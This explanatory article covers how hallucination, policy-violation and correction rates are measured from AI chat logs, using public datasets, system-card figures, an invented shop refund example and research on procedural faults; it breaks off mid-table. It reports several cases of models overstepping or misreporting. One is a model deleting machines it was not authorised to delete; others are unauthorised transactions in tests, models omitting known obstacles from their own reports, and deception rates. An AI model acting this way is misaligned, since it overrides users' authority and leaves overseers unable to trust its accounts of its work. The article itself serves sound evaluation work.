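# Measuring hallucinations, policy violations and corrections from AI chat logs

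## What conversation logs record and what a rate requires

Organisations that run AI chat systems usually keep a log of each conversation. The log holds the messages, their times and the version of the model that answered. Some logs also hold the documents the system looked up, the results of any software tools it used, and what human staff did with its output. Companies and researchers use these logs to estimate how often an AI goes wrong with real users, mostly by counting hallucinations, policy violations and corrections. A *hallucination* is a statement by the AI that is false or that the evidence available to it does not support. A *policy violation* is an output, omission or action that breaks a written rule in force at the time. The *correction rate* is the share of the AI's outputs that a person edits, rejects, overrides or disputes.

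In a report on monitoring AI systems after release, the US standards agency NIST (2026) described best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Two companies that each report a hallucination rate of 5% may therefore have counted different things.

### What a log holds

What a log contains depends on the deployment. An open assistant such as ChatGPT takes questions on any subject, and its log is mostly the text of the user's messages and the AI's answers, perhaps with a web search or a thumbs-down. A reviewer usually has to look outside the log to check whether an answer was true. A customer-support bot works from a company's own material, so its log can also include the help pages it retrieved, its lookups in the order system, and the point at which it handed the conversation to an operator (a human support worker who supervises, edits or takes over from the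 AI). A drafting tool proposes replies that an operator sends, changes or discards, so a complete log needs both the draft and the sent message for every reply.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its fields for AI systems include the standing instructions a company gives the model, the search query, and the documents the search returned. The basic entry in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a single call to a model, which either responds or requests a tool. One customer question can therefore take up several entries, and an analyst needs a conversation ID to join them. Software does not always have that ID, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* calls for recording it when it is "readily available".

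### A refund question

In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI tool to draft replies to customers. On 2 March a customer asks about returning an unopened kettle and about when the refund will arrive. The tool searches the shop's help pages and retrieves the one on returns. It then queries the order system, which lists a delivery date of 12 February and payment by card. The tool drafts a reply saying that the kettle arrived on 12 February, is within the 30-day return period, and will be refunded to the card within three working days. An operator changes "three" to "ten" and sends the reply. On 4 March the customer writes again, this time by email, to say that the returns form rejected the request because the return period is 14 days.

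Suppose the shop had shortened the period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March, and a reviewer opens the log in April to find out what went wrong. The log records the help page's ID and relevance score, as OpenTelemetry's own example does, but not its version or text. (The field accepts any structure, so the shop could have added both.) The page under that ID now gives 14 days, but the reviewer can't tell from the log whether the copy the AI used on 2 March did too. That copy may still have given 30, because nobody had updated the page or because the system was searching an old copy. In that case the AI repeated its evidence faithfully, and the shop needs to fix its help pages. If the copy already gave 14, the AI's figure had no support, and the shop needs to fix the model or its instructions.

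The rule can also change over time. If the 14-day period covers only orders placed from 1 March onwards, the AI was right and the returns form was wrong. To decide whether the reply broke a rule, the reviewer needs the rule's wording on 2 March and the orders it applied to. If the shop overwrites its policy page when the rule changes, the page no longer shows either.

Other losses are harder to notice. If the shop stored only the message it sent, the log has no record of the change from three days to ten, and the shop cannot count corrections. If it did not store the result of the order lookup, repeating the lookup in April returns the order as it stands in April. The shop can connect the email of 4 March to the chat only if it can match the customer across both channels. Otherwise the log has two separate conversations, and the first looks like a success. The shop can avoid these problems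 with simple engineering, by keeping dated copies of the help pages and rules, the draft alongside the sent text, and a customer ID, but it has to save them at the time.

### Who can see logs

The shop, as the deployer, has the fullest record because the help pages, order system and operators are its own. The model's developer may see the text that passes through its service, depending on the contract, but would not normally see the operator's edit or the later email. A developer that runs its own assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both developer and deployer.

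Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, explain that developers can sample their own production traffic (conversations with real users, not tests), but outside evaluators generally cannot because the conversations are private. Companies also withhold logs to keep them from competitors, according to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Independent research relies heavily on two public collections.

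WildChat comes from a web page that offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats collected and released. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the page asked for that consent twice. The one-million release has 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes later models such as GPT-4o and o1. It records the time of every reply, precise to the second, and a hashed (scrambled) version of the user's IP address. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that this release has no user ratings and that its public version leaves out chats flagged as toxic.

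LMSYS-Chat-1M covers a shorter period and more models. Zheng and colleagues collected its million conversations between April and August 2023 on their own free website, where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors gave consent by accepting the site's mandatory terms of use. Each record has a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for harmful content. These fields don't include message times or a user identifier, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) cites the limited metadata as a reason to prefer WildChat.

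Neither the LMSYS chats nor WildChat is a fair sample of ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found it heavily skewed towards experienced "power" users. WildChat's later months also contain so many templated requests, of the kind a program sends, that they ended their main analysis before September 2024. By the end of the period they studied, simple fact lookups made up 49.2% of tasks in Copilot and 16.6% in WildChat, while text generation made up 11.6% and 55.3%. The same model could easily have different hallucination rates in the two because of this difference in tasks.

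Both are also logs of open assistants, with nothing like the shop's help page, order lookup or operator edit. They can still be useful. Sheahan and Carroll roughly predicted production rates by replaying WildChat, which meant feeding the openings of its conversations to newer models and grading the new replies.

### What a rate needs

Readers can interpret a rate only if they know what its numerator and denominator count. Reporting a rate therefore requires defining the fault, choosing the unit (a claim, an answer, a conversation or a customer), deciding which units belong in the denominator, and stating the population and the period.

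In the shop's case, assume that the 14-day rule did apply and that the operator was right about the ten days. The AI's draft then contained three claims, about the delivery date, the return period and the refund time, and two were false. The error rate is two out of three by claim, but one out of one by answer or by customer. By conversation, it is one out of two if the email counts as a second conversation. If the shop grades the message it sent instead of the draft, only one of three claims is false.

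Real data show the same effect. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, hand-labelled 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with exactly two answers. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%). Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often both answers in a conversation contain hallucinations. If the two answers had failed independently, about 53% of the conversations would have had at least one hallucination. The actual share was lower because the failures were concentrated in fewer conversations, with two bad answers in 88 conversations and one in 75.

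The choice of unit can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, compares models on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of the claims made by its older model o3, and at least one major error in 22.0% of o3's answers. For gpt-5-thinking the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the error rate fell by 65% per claim and 78% per answer. When it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI cautioned that error rates per claim are far lower than rates per answer, because most answers contain many claims. Yet the two rates for gpt-5-thinking are nearly equal. They also differ in which errors they count, since the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate covers only major ones.

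A hallucination rate depends on which replies the analyst includes in the denominator. In about 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled, the user sent a single message saying hello. An analyst who includes the replies to those greetings will get a lower rate than one who includes only answers that state a fact. Either choice is defensible if the analyst reports it.

Which conversations are sampled matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a deception rate, meaning how often it misrepresented its reasoning or actions, of 1.6% in production traffic and 5.4% on an adversarial set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warned against reading the results as production rates.

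Researchers also narrow the population, often for good practical reasons. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations without redacted names, unsafe content or very long questions, and later dropped the groups made up mainly of stories and code. This reduced a million conversations to about 25,600, from which they picked 400 typical ones. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat and removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000. A rate from either study describes only the conversations that remained after filtering. Similarly, when some of a company's traffic never reaches a reviewer, its own figures describe only the traffic that does.

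A rate for the shop's whole first quarter would mix two return rules and quite possibly two versions of the model. A usable statement would be that 5% of the replies the tool drafted in March to English-language refund questions gave a return period or refund time that differed from the rule in force for that order.

### Prevalence and the AI judge

The true share of units with a given fault is its *prevalence*. The shop could observe prevalence only by reading every reply without error, so it estimates it from a sample. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find the fault in 50, the estimate is 5%. A *confidence interval* gives the range of prevalences reasonably compatible with that result. The simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of replies. Here it runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. If the shop drew many such samples,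 about 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence.

The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for reviewers' mistakes. Its formula assumes that the units are independent and that faults are not too rare, but answers from the same conversation are not independent. Failures cluster so strongly in Ren and colleagues' data that their 800 answers would estimate a rate about as precisely as 510 independent ones.

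Reading thousands of replies is slow, so many organisations use an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to label conversations for a given fault. To test the judge, the shop runs it on the replies its reviewers have already read and treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct. These are the *reference labels*. Invented results for the 1,000 replies might look like this:

| | Fault, by reference label | No fault, by reference label | Total |
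|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real faults that it flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Its *specificity* is the share of faultless replies that it does not flag (912 of 950, or 96%). Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real faults (40 of 78, or 51%). Nearly half of its flags are wrong, despite the high specificity, because faultless replies are much more common than faulty ones. If prevalence fell to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would drop to about 17%.

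The judge flags 7.8% of replies, compared with the 5% the reviewers found, so a company that published the judge's count as its error rate would overstate the problem by more than half. Automated tools can also undercount. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 5%, but Zheng and colleagues had come across many potentially harmful chats that it missed, and they expected the true share to be higher.

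## Hallucination: false claims, unsupported claims and how to count them

Researchers use the word *hallucination* for at least three faults. A claim is *false* if it did not match the facts when the AI gave the answer. A claim is *unsupported* if nothing in the AI's evidence backs it up. That evidence can include retrieved documents, tool results and the user's messages. A claim is *in conflict* if it contradicts the AI's sources, an earlier message or another part of the same answer. Some researchers also count an answer to the wrong question as a hallucination, because it conflicts with the user's request.

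The definition of hallucination can change the measured rate by a third or more. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers (31.4%), counting 157 that conflicted with known facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the context. Counting only the factual conflicts gives a rate of 19.6%, though each answer got only one category, so a few of the other 94 may also contain false claims. In one of the 85 answers that conflicted with the user's input, the user had asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. A reviewer looking for false claims would find nothing wrong with that answer, and a safety reviewer might prefer it.

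### Hard cases

Some answers are faulty under one definition and sound under another:

| Case | False? | Unsupported? | In conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim with no source | No | Yes | No |
| Faithful quotation of an outdated help page | Yes | No | No |
| Hedged guess | Depends on the labelling rule | Yes | Usually not |
| Answer that accepts a false premise | Not in what it states, but in what it implies | Usually | If the sources cover the point |
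| Invented company rule | Yes | Usually | If the sources give the real rule |

Suppose the online shop's AI tool tells a customer that vinegar removes limescale from a kettle, which is true but not mentioned on any help page. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they tested two existing detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises consumers in India on legal complaints. Only about 30% of the detectors' flags were real hallucinations, because the detectors also flagged polite offers, follow-up questions and common sense.

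Anaokar and colleagues' detector retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, scores each suspect passage from 1 to 5 for severity, and drops anything below 4. This raised precision to about 55%. In one reply, the detector scored a closing offer of help as 1. It scored two phone numbers for a state consumer commission as 5 because the documents did not contain them. The numbers could still have been correct, but checking them against the documents cannot show whether they were. The detector also wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat.

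A strict test for support is of little use with an open assistant that answers from memory. It has no retrieved documents, so nearly all its claims would count as unsupported. Analysts have to look for false claims instead.

The opposite problem would arise in the kettle example if the AI faithfully repeated an outdated returns page. Its claim would be supported by the page but false, so a shop that checks only whether claims are supported would record no fault.

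A hedged guess is harder to label. If refunds take ten days, "refunds take three days" is false, but "it might be three days" is almost impossible to refute. If reviewers let every hedged claim pass, a model can lower its hallucination rate by adding "might". Reviewers can instead label the claim as if the hedge were absent and record the hedge separately.

A customer might ask, "Since you pay for return postage, where do I print the label?" and the tool might answer, "On your orders page." The label is there, but the shop doesn't pay for return postage, and the customer now has good reason to think it does. A reviewer who checks only what the reply states will miss this, so the labelling guide has to cover an answer's unstated assumptions. OpenAI tested an extreme version by removing the images from questions about charts. It classed 87% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 9% for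 gpt-5-thinking.

The best-known case of a chatbot misstating a company rule is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

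Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement that conflicted with the page it linked to. People often cite the case as an AI hallucination, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have invented the rule or repeated an old script word for word.

A company with good logs can give each claim two labels, one for truth and one for support. The combination then helps to show whether to repair the help pages or the model. True but unsupported claims did no harm this time, though the AI may have been guessing. (A claim can pass both tests and still be forbidden, for example if the AI correctly gives out another customer's address. That is a policy violation.)

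### From an answer to a rate

Most claim-level rates come from splitting an answer into claims, checking each one and adding up the results. In a typical example, OpenAI used two public sets of test questions. LongFact asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI's model o3 listed all the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the question. Further copies of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The claim-level rate is the number of incorrect claims divided by the total.

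There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. By the earlier count, two of the three claims in the kettle draft were false (67%). If the reviewer also counts the true statement that the refund will go to the card, two of four are false (50%). "Within the 30-day return period" can also be split into the length of the period and whether the kettle falls inside it. Both are false, which makes three false claims out of five (60%).

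Analysts also need a rule for counting claims labeled "unsure". Suppose a checker marks 85 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure. Counting the unsure claims as correct gives an error rate of 5%, leaving them out gives 5.6%, and counting them as errors gives 15%.

The averaging method can change which system looks better. Anaokar and colleagues compared five designs of their chatbot in simulated conversations, 30 for each design, and used their detector to count hallucinations. When they pooled all the turns, adding an instruction to stick to the retrieved documents reduced hallucinations from 0.82 to 0.77 per turn. When they averaged within each conversation first, the rate rose from 0.79 to 0.89 with the same instruction.

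In another pair, the chatbot that edited its own replies had fewer hallucinations per turn than the one that checked each claim (0.45 against 0.59), but more of its conversations contained at least one (57% against 50%). Each design had 30 conversations, so the second gap is two conversations and could easily be chance. The unit used for counting makes a much bigger difference. In the basic design, 94% of tokens (words and pieces of words) were free of hallucinations, but 60% of conversations contained at least one.

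### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's August 2025 rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking belong to a comparison of four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web. An AI judge, which also had web access, looked for major and minor factual errors in their answers. The first three columns are figures OpenAI published, and the last is a calculation from them:

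| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

An average gpt-5-thinking answer contains 7.2 correct claims, which make up 95.5% of its claims, so it has about 7.5 claims in all. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 71% of answers (0.955^7.5) would be entirely correct and 29% would contain at least one error. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of answers.

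Uneven length can explain a small part of this gap. If half the answers had no factual claims and the other half had 15, the expected share would drop from 29% to 25%. Clustering of errors could explain more, since a model that gets the subject of a question wrong will often make several errors in a row. But it probably doesn't explain all of the gap. The average answer contained about 0.34 incorrect claims. If all the incorrect claims were in 4.8% of answers, each of those answers would have about seven, which is almost every claim in an answer of average length.

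The remaining explanation is severity, because the answer rate leaves out minor errors. If errors were independent and answers equally long, gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% would mean that about one in seven of its incorrect claims was major, compared with rather more than one in five for o3. So gpt-5-thinking may have improved more per answer than per claim because a smaller share of its errors were major, or because its errors were more clustered. OpenAI's figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

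To check the judge, OpenAI asked people to assess the claims that the judge had extracted. They agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims, and the 25% disagreement is large relative to the 4.5% rate in question. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, which is plausible because the judge can search the web. But the people saw only the claims that the judge had extracted, so this check could not reveal any claims that the judge had missed.

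The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was smaller on real traffic than on the public test sets. On the test sets, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. On ChatGPT prompts, its claim-level error rate was a little over a third of o3's.

### Later figures

OpenAI again used prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations to test GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its answers contained major errors. The same comparison put GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas the August figures for nominally the same model were 4.5% and 4.8%. Its rate of incorrect claims had fallen by three quarters, while its share of answers with major errors had risen by half. New prompts, a new judge, a different way of splitting claims or an updated model could all have contributed, so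 the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Starting with GPT-5.5, the factuality tests in OpenAI's system cards have mostly used deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contain an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per answer. A user who reads whole answers would hardly notice the improvement. The 23% seems to refer to a fall in the error rate. If so, and if errors cluster as before, GPT-5.5 must make roughly a quarter more claims per answer.

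OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers three sets of prompts: ordinary fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect how common errors are in production. The answer-level measure now counts answers with any factual error, instead of only those with a major one.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and tested them on the same three sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on every set. Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

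For GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI went back to using only flagged conversations and added a second measure of whether the model repeats the error that the user reported. The second measure shows whether OpenAI has fixed a known fault, while the general error rate also counts new ones. Two cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also report on cases flagged by users.

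These tests can show whether a new model is better on difficult questions, but a reader cannot convert a 60% reduction on hard prompts into a rate for ordinary ones. Using flagged conversations also biases the comparison somewhat towards the newer model, because they were selected for an earlier model's failures. A new model that failed equally often overall, but on different questions, would look better on this set.

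OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on representative ChatGPT prompts to look for deceptive behaviour. This test is the closest thing to a representative hallucination measure for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but suspects that some were false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations. The removal may also have affected the two models differently.

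### Hand-labelled conversations

Ren and colleagues' dataset, AuthenHallu, is rare in that people labelled every answer and outsiders can inspect the result. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 of its 400 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One of the three then labelled the other 200 alone.

The rate varied widely by topic. It was 60% for mathematics and for dates and calendars, 36% for medical questions, 32% for geography and world affairs, 28% for finance, and 17% for business writing. The annotators found no hallucinations in six topics, including jokes and two kinds of greeting. These figures are rough because each topic has only about 17 conversations on average.

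The overall rate of 31.4% can't be applied to current assistants, because the conversations date from 2023 and 46% of them were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model of that time. Only five of the 400 conversations were with GPT-4. The dataset is more useful today for testing hallucination detectors.

Ren and colleagues gave the 800 answers to six open-weight models and asked each to label them "Hallucination" or "No Hallucination". The models had no web access and saw no worked examples. The last column is again a calculation, from the published precision and recall:

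| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 42% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 14% |

An analyst who reported the judge's count would publish a rate of 42%, 32% or 14%, depending on the judge. Qwen-3-32B came very close to the true 31.4% because its errors nearly cancelled out, with 89 real hallucinations missed and 94 sound answers flagged. These errors would not cancel out on logs with fewer hallucinations. Majority votes among several models did no better than Qwen-3-32B alone, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All six models are small by current standards and had to judge from memory, so a stronger judge with a search tool should do considerably better.

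### Answering less

A model can't state a falsehood if it declines to answer, so its hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. Analysts use at least three denominators. Let C be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, W the share it answers wrongly, and N the share it does not answer, so that C + W + N = 1. The hallucination rate can mean W, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly; W/(C + W), the share of attempted answers that are wrong; or W/(W + N), the share of wrong answers among questions that the model answers wrongly or not at all.

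OpenAI tested its models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. OpenAI published C and W, and the other columns follow from them:

| Model | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | No answer (N) | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
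| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

OpenAI uses W as its hallucination rate here. Gpt-5-thinking-nano has a lower rate than gpt-5-thinking, even though it answered only 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 55%. Gpt-5-thinking-mini has about a third of o4-mini's rate, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Nearly all of that difference comes from gpt-5-thinking-mini declining to answer half the questions, which is an improvement for users who would rather see "I don't know" than a wrong answer.

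The third denominator produces the most alarming numbers. GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86% on a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Substack writer karozieminski explains that this is the share of its non-correct responses in which it made something up instead of declining. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%.

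In production logs, an AI can avoid answering by refusing, asking a question back, passing the customer to an operator, or replying too vaguely to check. Such a reply contains no claims, so it has no effect on a claim-level rate. In an answer-level rate it counts as an answer without errors, unless the analyst excludes it.

Suppose the shop tries two tools on the same 1,000 refund questions. Tool A answers 900 and gets 45 wrong, an error rate of 5% per answer. Tool B answers 500, gets 15 wrong (3%) and passes the rest to operators. Tool B has the lower error rate, but it gave 485 correct answers, compared with Tool A's 855. Its error rate may also be lower only because it skipped the harder questions. If Tool A answered the same 500 questions and also got 15 of them wrong, the two tools were equally accurate on those questions.

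The shop should therefore publish the *answer rate* (90% for Tool A and 50% for Tool B) next to the hallucination rate. The remainder is the *abstention rate*. Reviewers need to read a sample of the conversations in which the tool declined to answer, because declining is often right. If the help pages contained the answer to 350 of the 500 questions that Tool B declined, 70% of its abstentions were unnecessary. Models also answer questions they should decline. On AbstentionBench, a set of tests that includes questions with missing information or no possible answer, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 declined 44% (this measure is called *recall*).

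A third companion figure is the share of customers whose need the shop addressed, whether through the AI or an operator. This figure is also lower when replies are true but useless, such as a correct account of the returns policy given to someone who asked where their parcel was. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because the shop has to check what happened after the chat ended, including the operator's reply or an email two days later.

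## Policy violations: rules, omissions and severity

A reply can be accurate and well supported and still break a rule. Suppose the online shop lets its staff give a 20% credit to customers who threaten to leave, but has told its AI tool not to mention this. If the tool tells a customer about the credit, its statement is true but violates the policy. To count such violations, a reviewer needs the rules as well as the facts, and often a record of what the AI did, because some violations don't appear in its messages.

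### Whose rules

The model's developer sets content rules for everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's rules cover subjects such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and help with crime. The company that deploys the model adds business rules, such as how long customers have to return goods and who may approve a large refund. The law adds duties that neither company can waive. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. EU consumer law gives most online buyers 14 days from delivery to cancel a purchase.

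Several rules can apply to one action. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to follow its own policy on high-risk actions and any policy the deploying company supplies on when to ask the user for confirmation. If the deploying company's policy is stricter than OpenAI's, that company will record violations where OpenAI would record none. Anyone who publishes a violation rate therefore has to say which policy they used.

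The same words can also break a rule with one user but not another. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content, emotional reliance and eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether those limits apply, so the log has to include the user's age or the prediction.

### Violations and hallucinations

If the tool tells a customer that a Polish kettle comes from Portugal, it has made a false statement but probably hasn't broken a written rule. Giving the wrong return period is both a false statement and a violation. Some companies have a general rule that all answers must be accurate, which makes every false statement a violation. These companies should leave that rule out of the violation count, or at least report the overlap, to avoid counting the same fault twice.

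The two rates can move in opposite directions. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a set of difficult mental-health conversations, the share of replies within policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On SimpleQA, the share of questions the model answered wrongly rose from 49% to 52%. The increase is small, but with about 4,000 questions it is probably not noise.

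### Omissions, skipped steps and tool actions

Suppose the shop's tool writes "I've refunded €40 to your card". The message is true and polite, but the tool records might show that it never looked up the delivery date, or that it issued the refund before an operator had approved it.

An omission is hard to find because there is no text to search for. The reviewer first has to find the conversations in which the rule required the act, and these are also the denominator of the omission rate. If the tool must mention the right to cancel whenever a customer asks about cancelling, its omission rate is the share of conversations with such a question in which it did not mention that right.

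AI systems also leave things out when they report on their own work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so a reviewer has to compare the report with the tool records to find what was left out.

Measuring forbidden actions requires the same records. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model couldn't find machines with the names the user gave, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

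To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran tests in simulated workplaces and measured, among other things, how often models made unauthorised transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 38.0% without a confirmation policy in its instructions and 7.4% with one. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tests to invite mistakes, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use, but they show that giving a model the rule can make a large difference. If the shop left a rule out of the tool's instructions, breaking it is still a violation, but the shop needs to fix the instructions first.

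Some violations become visible only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless alone but not alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, which may be in a separate conversation. A reviewer who grades one message at a time would pass a reply to such a request. In OpenAI's self-harm tests, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within policy in 94.5% of cases when OpenAI graded only the final reply to a fixed conversation. In long conversations with a simulated user, 85.6% of its messages stayed within policy. The two tests use different material, so length may not explain the whole gap.

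### DialFork

*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the AI's statements are plausible but it departs from the procedure it was supposed to follow, and calls this *procedural hallucination*. If a company has written the procedure down, departing from it is a policy violation, whether or not the AI states anything false.

They describe a procedure by its steps, the actions available to the AI, the rule for choosing the next step, and the goal. Changing different parts produces four faults. Take a user who wants to book an apartment viewing:

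- The AI follows the wrong procedure, and starts a search for apartments.
- It follows the right procedure but skips, repeats or reorders steps, for example by announcing that the viewing is booked before asking which apartment.
- It pursues a different goal, such as interesting the user in co-living.
- It keeps the goal but has a competing instruction, such as confirming every detail, that keeps getting in the way.

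Burdisso and colleagues used STAR, a public dataset in which people role-played 24 tasks, each with a written workflow. They gave the role-players' instructions to two copies of an open model, Gemma 4 31B, one playing the system and the other the user. This produced 2,134 conversations that followed the workflow. They then re-ran each conversation with the same random seed, so that it began almost the same way, and at one of four evenly spaced points inserted an instruction to commit one of the four faults. Each original has 16 faulty versions, which makes 36,278 conversations including the originals.

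Thirty annotators checked 428 of these conversations, from five of the tasks. They first rated how well each one followed its procedure, without knowing how Burdisso and colleagues had made it. For the first three faults, the average rating was 14 out of 100 when the fault began at the start and 58 when it began at the last of the four points. The unaltered conversations averaged 94. The annotators then saw the inserted instruction and confirmed that the AI had followed it in 91% of the faulty conversations. As a control, they also saw made-up instructions for unaltered conversations and wrongly confirmed 8% of them. They placed the start of the fault within one turn of the true point in 77% of cases.

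The rating of 58 is reasonable as an overall impression, since most of the conversation had gone well by then. But the most consequential step in a customer-support procedure, such as paying out money, often comes last. A company that scores whole conversations could give a passable mark to one that ended in an unauthorised refund. It is safer to mark each required step separately as a pass or fail.

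Burdisso and colleagues also tested automatic measures of how far a conversation strays. For single conversations, their FlowScore, which compares the order of steps, significantly outperformed every text-comparison method they tried. For sets of conversations, their FlowKL was no better than two existing measures. All three could help a company check whether a new AI handles requests in the same order as its operators did.

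DialFork can't show how often AI systems skip steps in practice. The researchers deliberately put a fault in 16 of every 17 conversations, and a model that has been told to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that makes a mistake on its own. The automatic methods also use only the text, so they would miss a skipped order lookup if the reply looked normal. Skipped steps are also less distinct from false statements than the definition suggests, since "your viewing is booked" in the example above is presumably untrue.

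### Turning a refund rule into a test

Suppose the shop's rule from 1 March reads: "Customers may return unopened items within 14 days. Check the delivery date. Refunds over €100 need an operator's approval." Two reviewers could apply this differently, so the shop rewrites it as a test:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer asks to return an unopened item |
| Required | Look up the delivery date before answering |
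| Forbidden | Offer a refund after the return period; issue more than €100 without an operator's approval |
| Exceptions | Faulty items, which have their own rule |
| Version | In force from 1 March |
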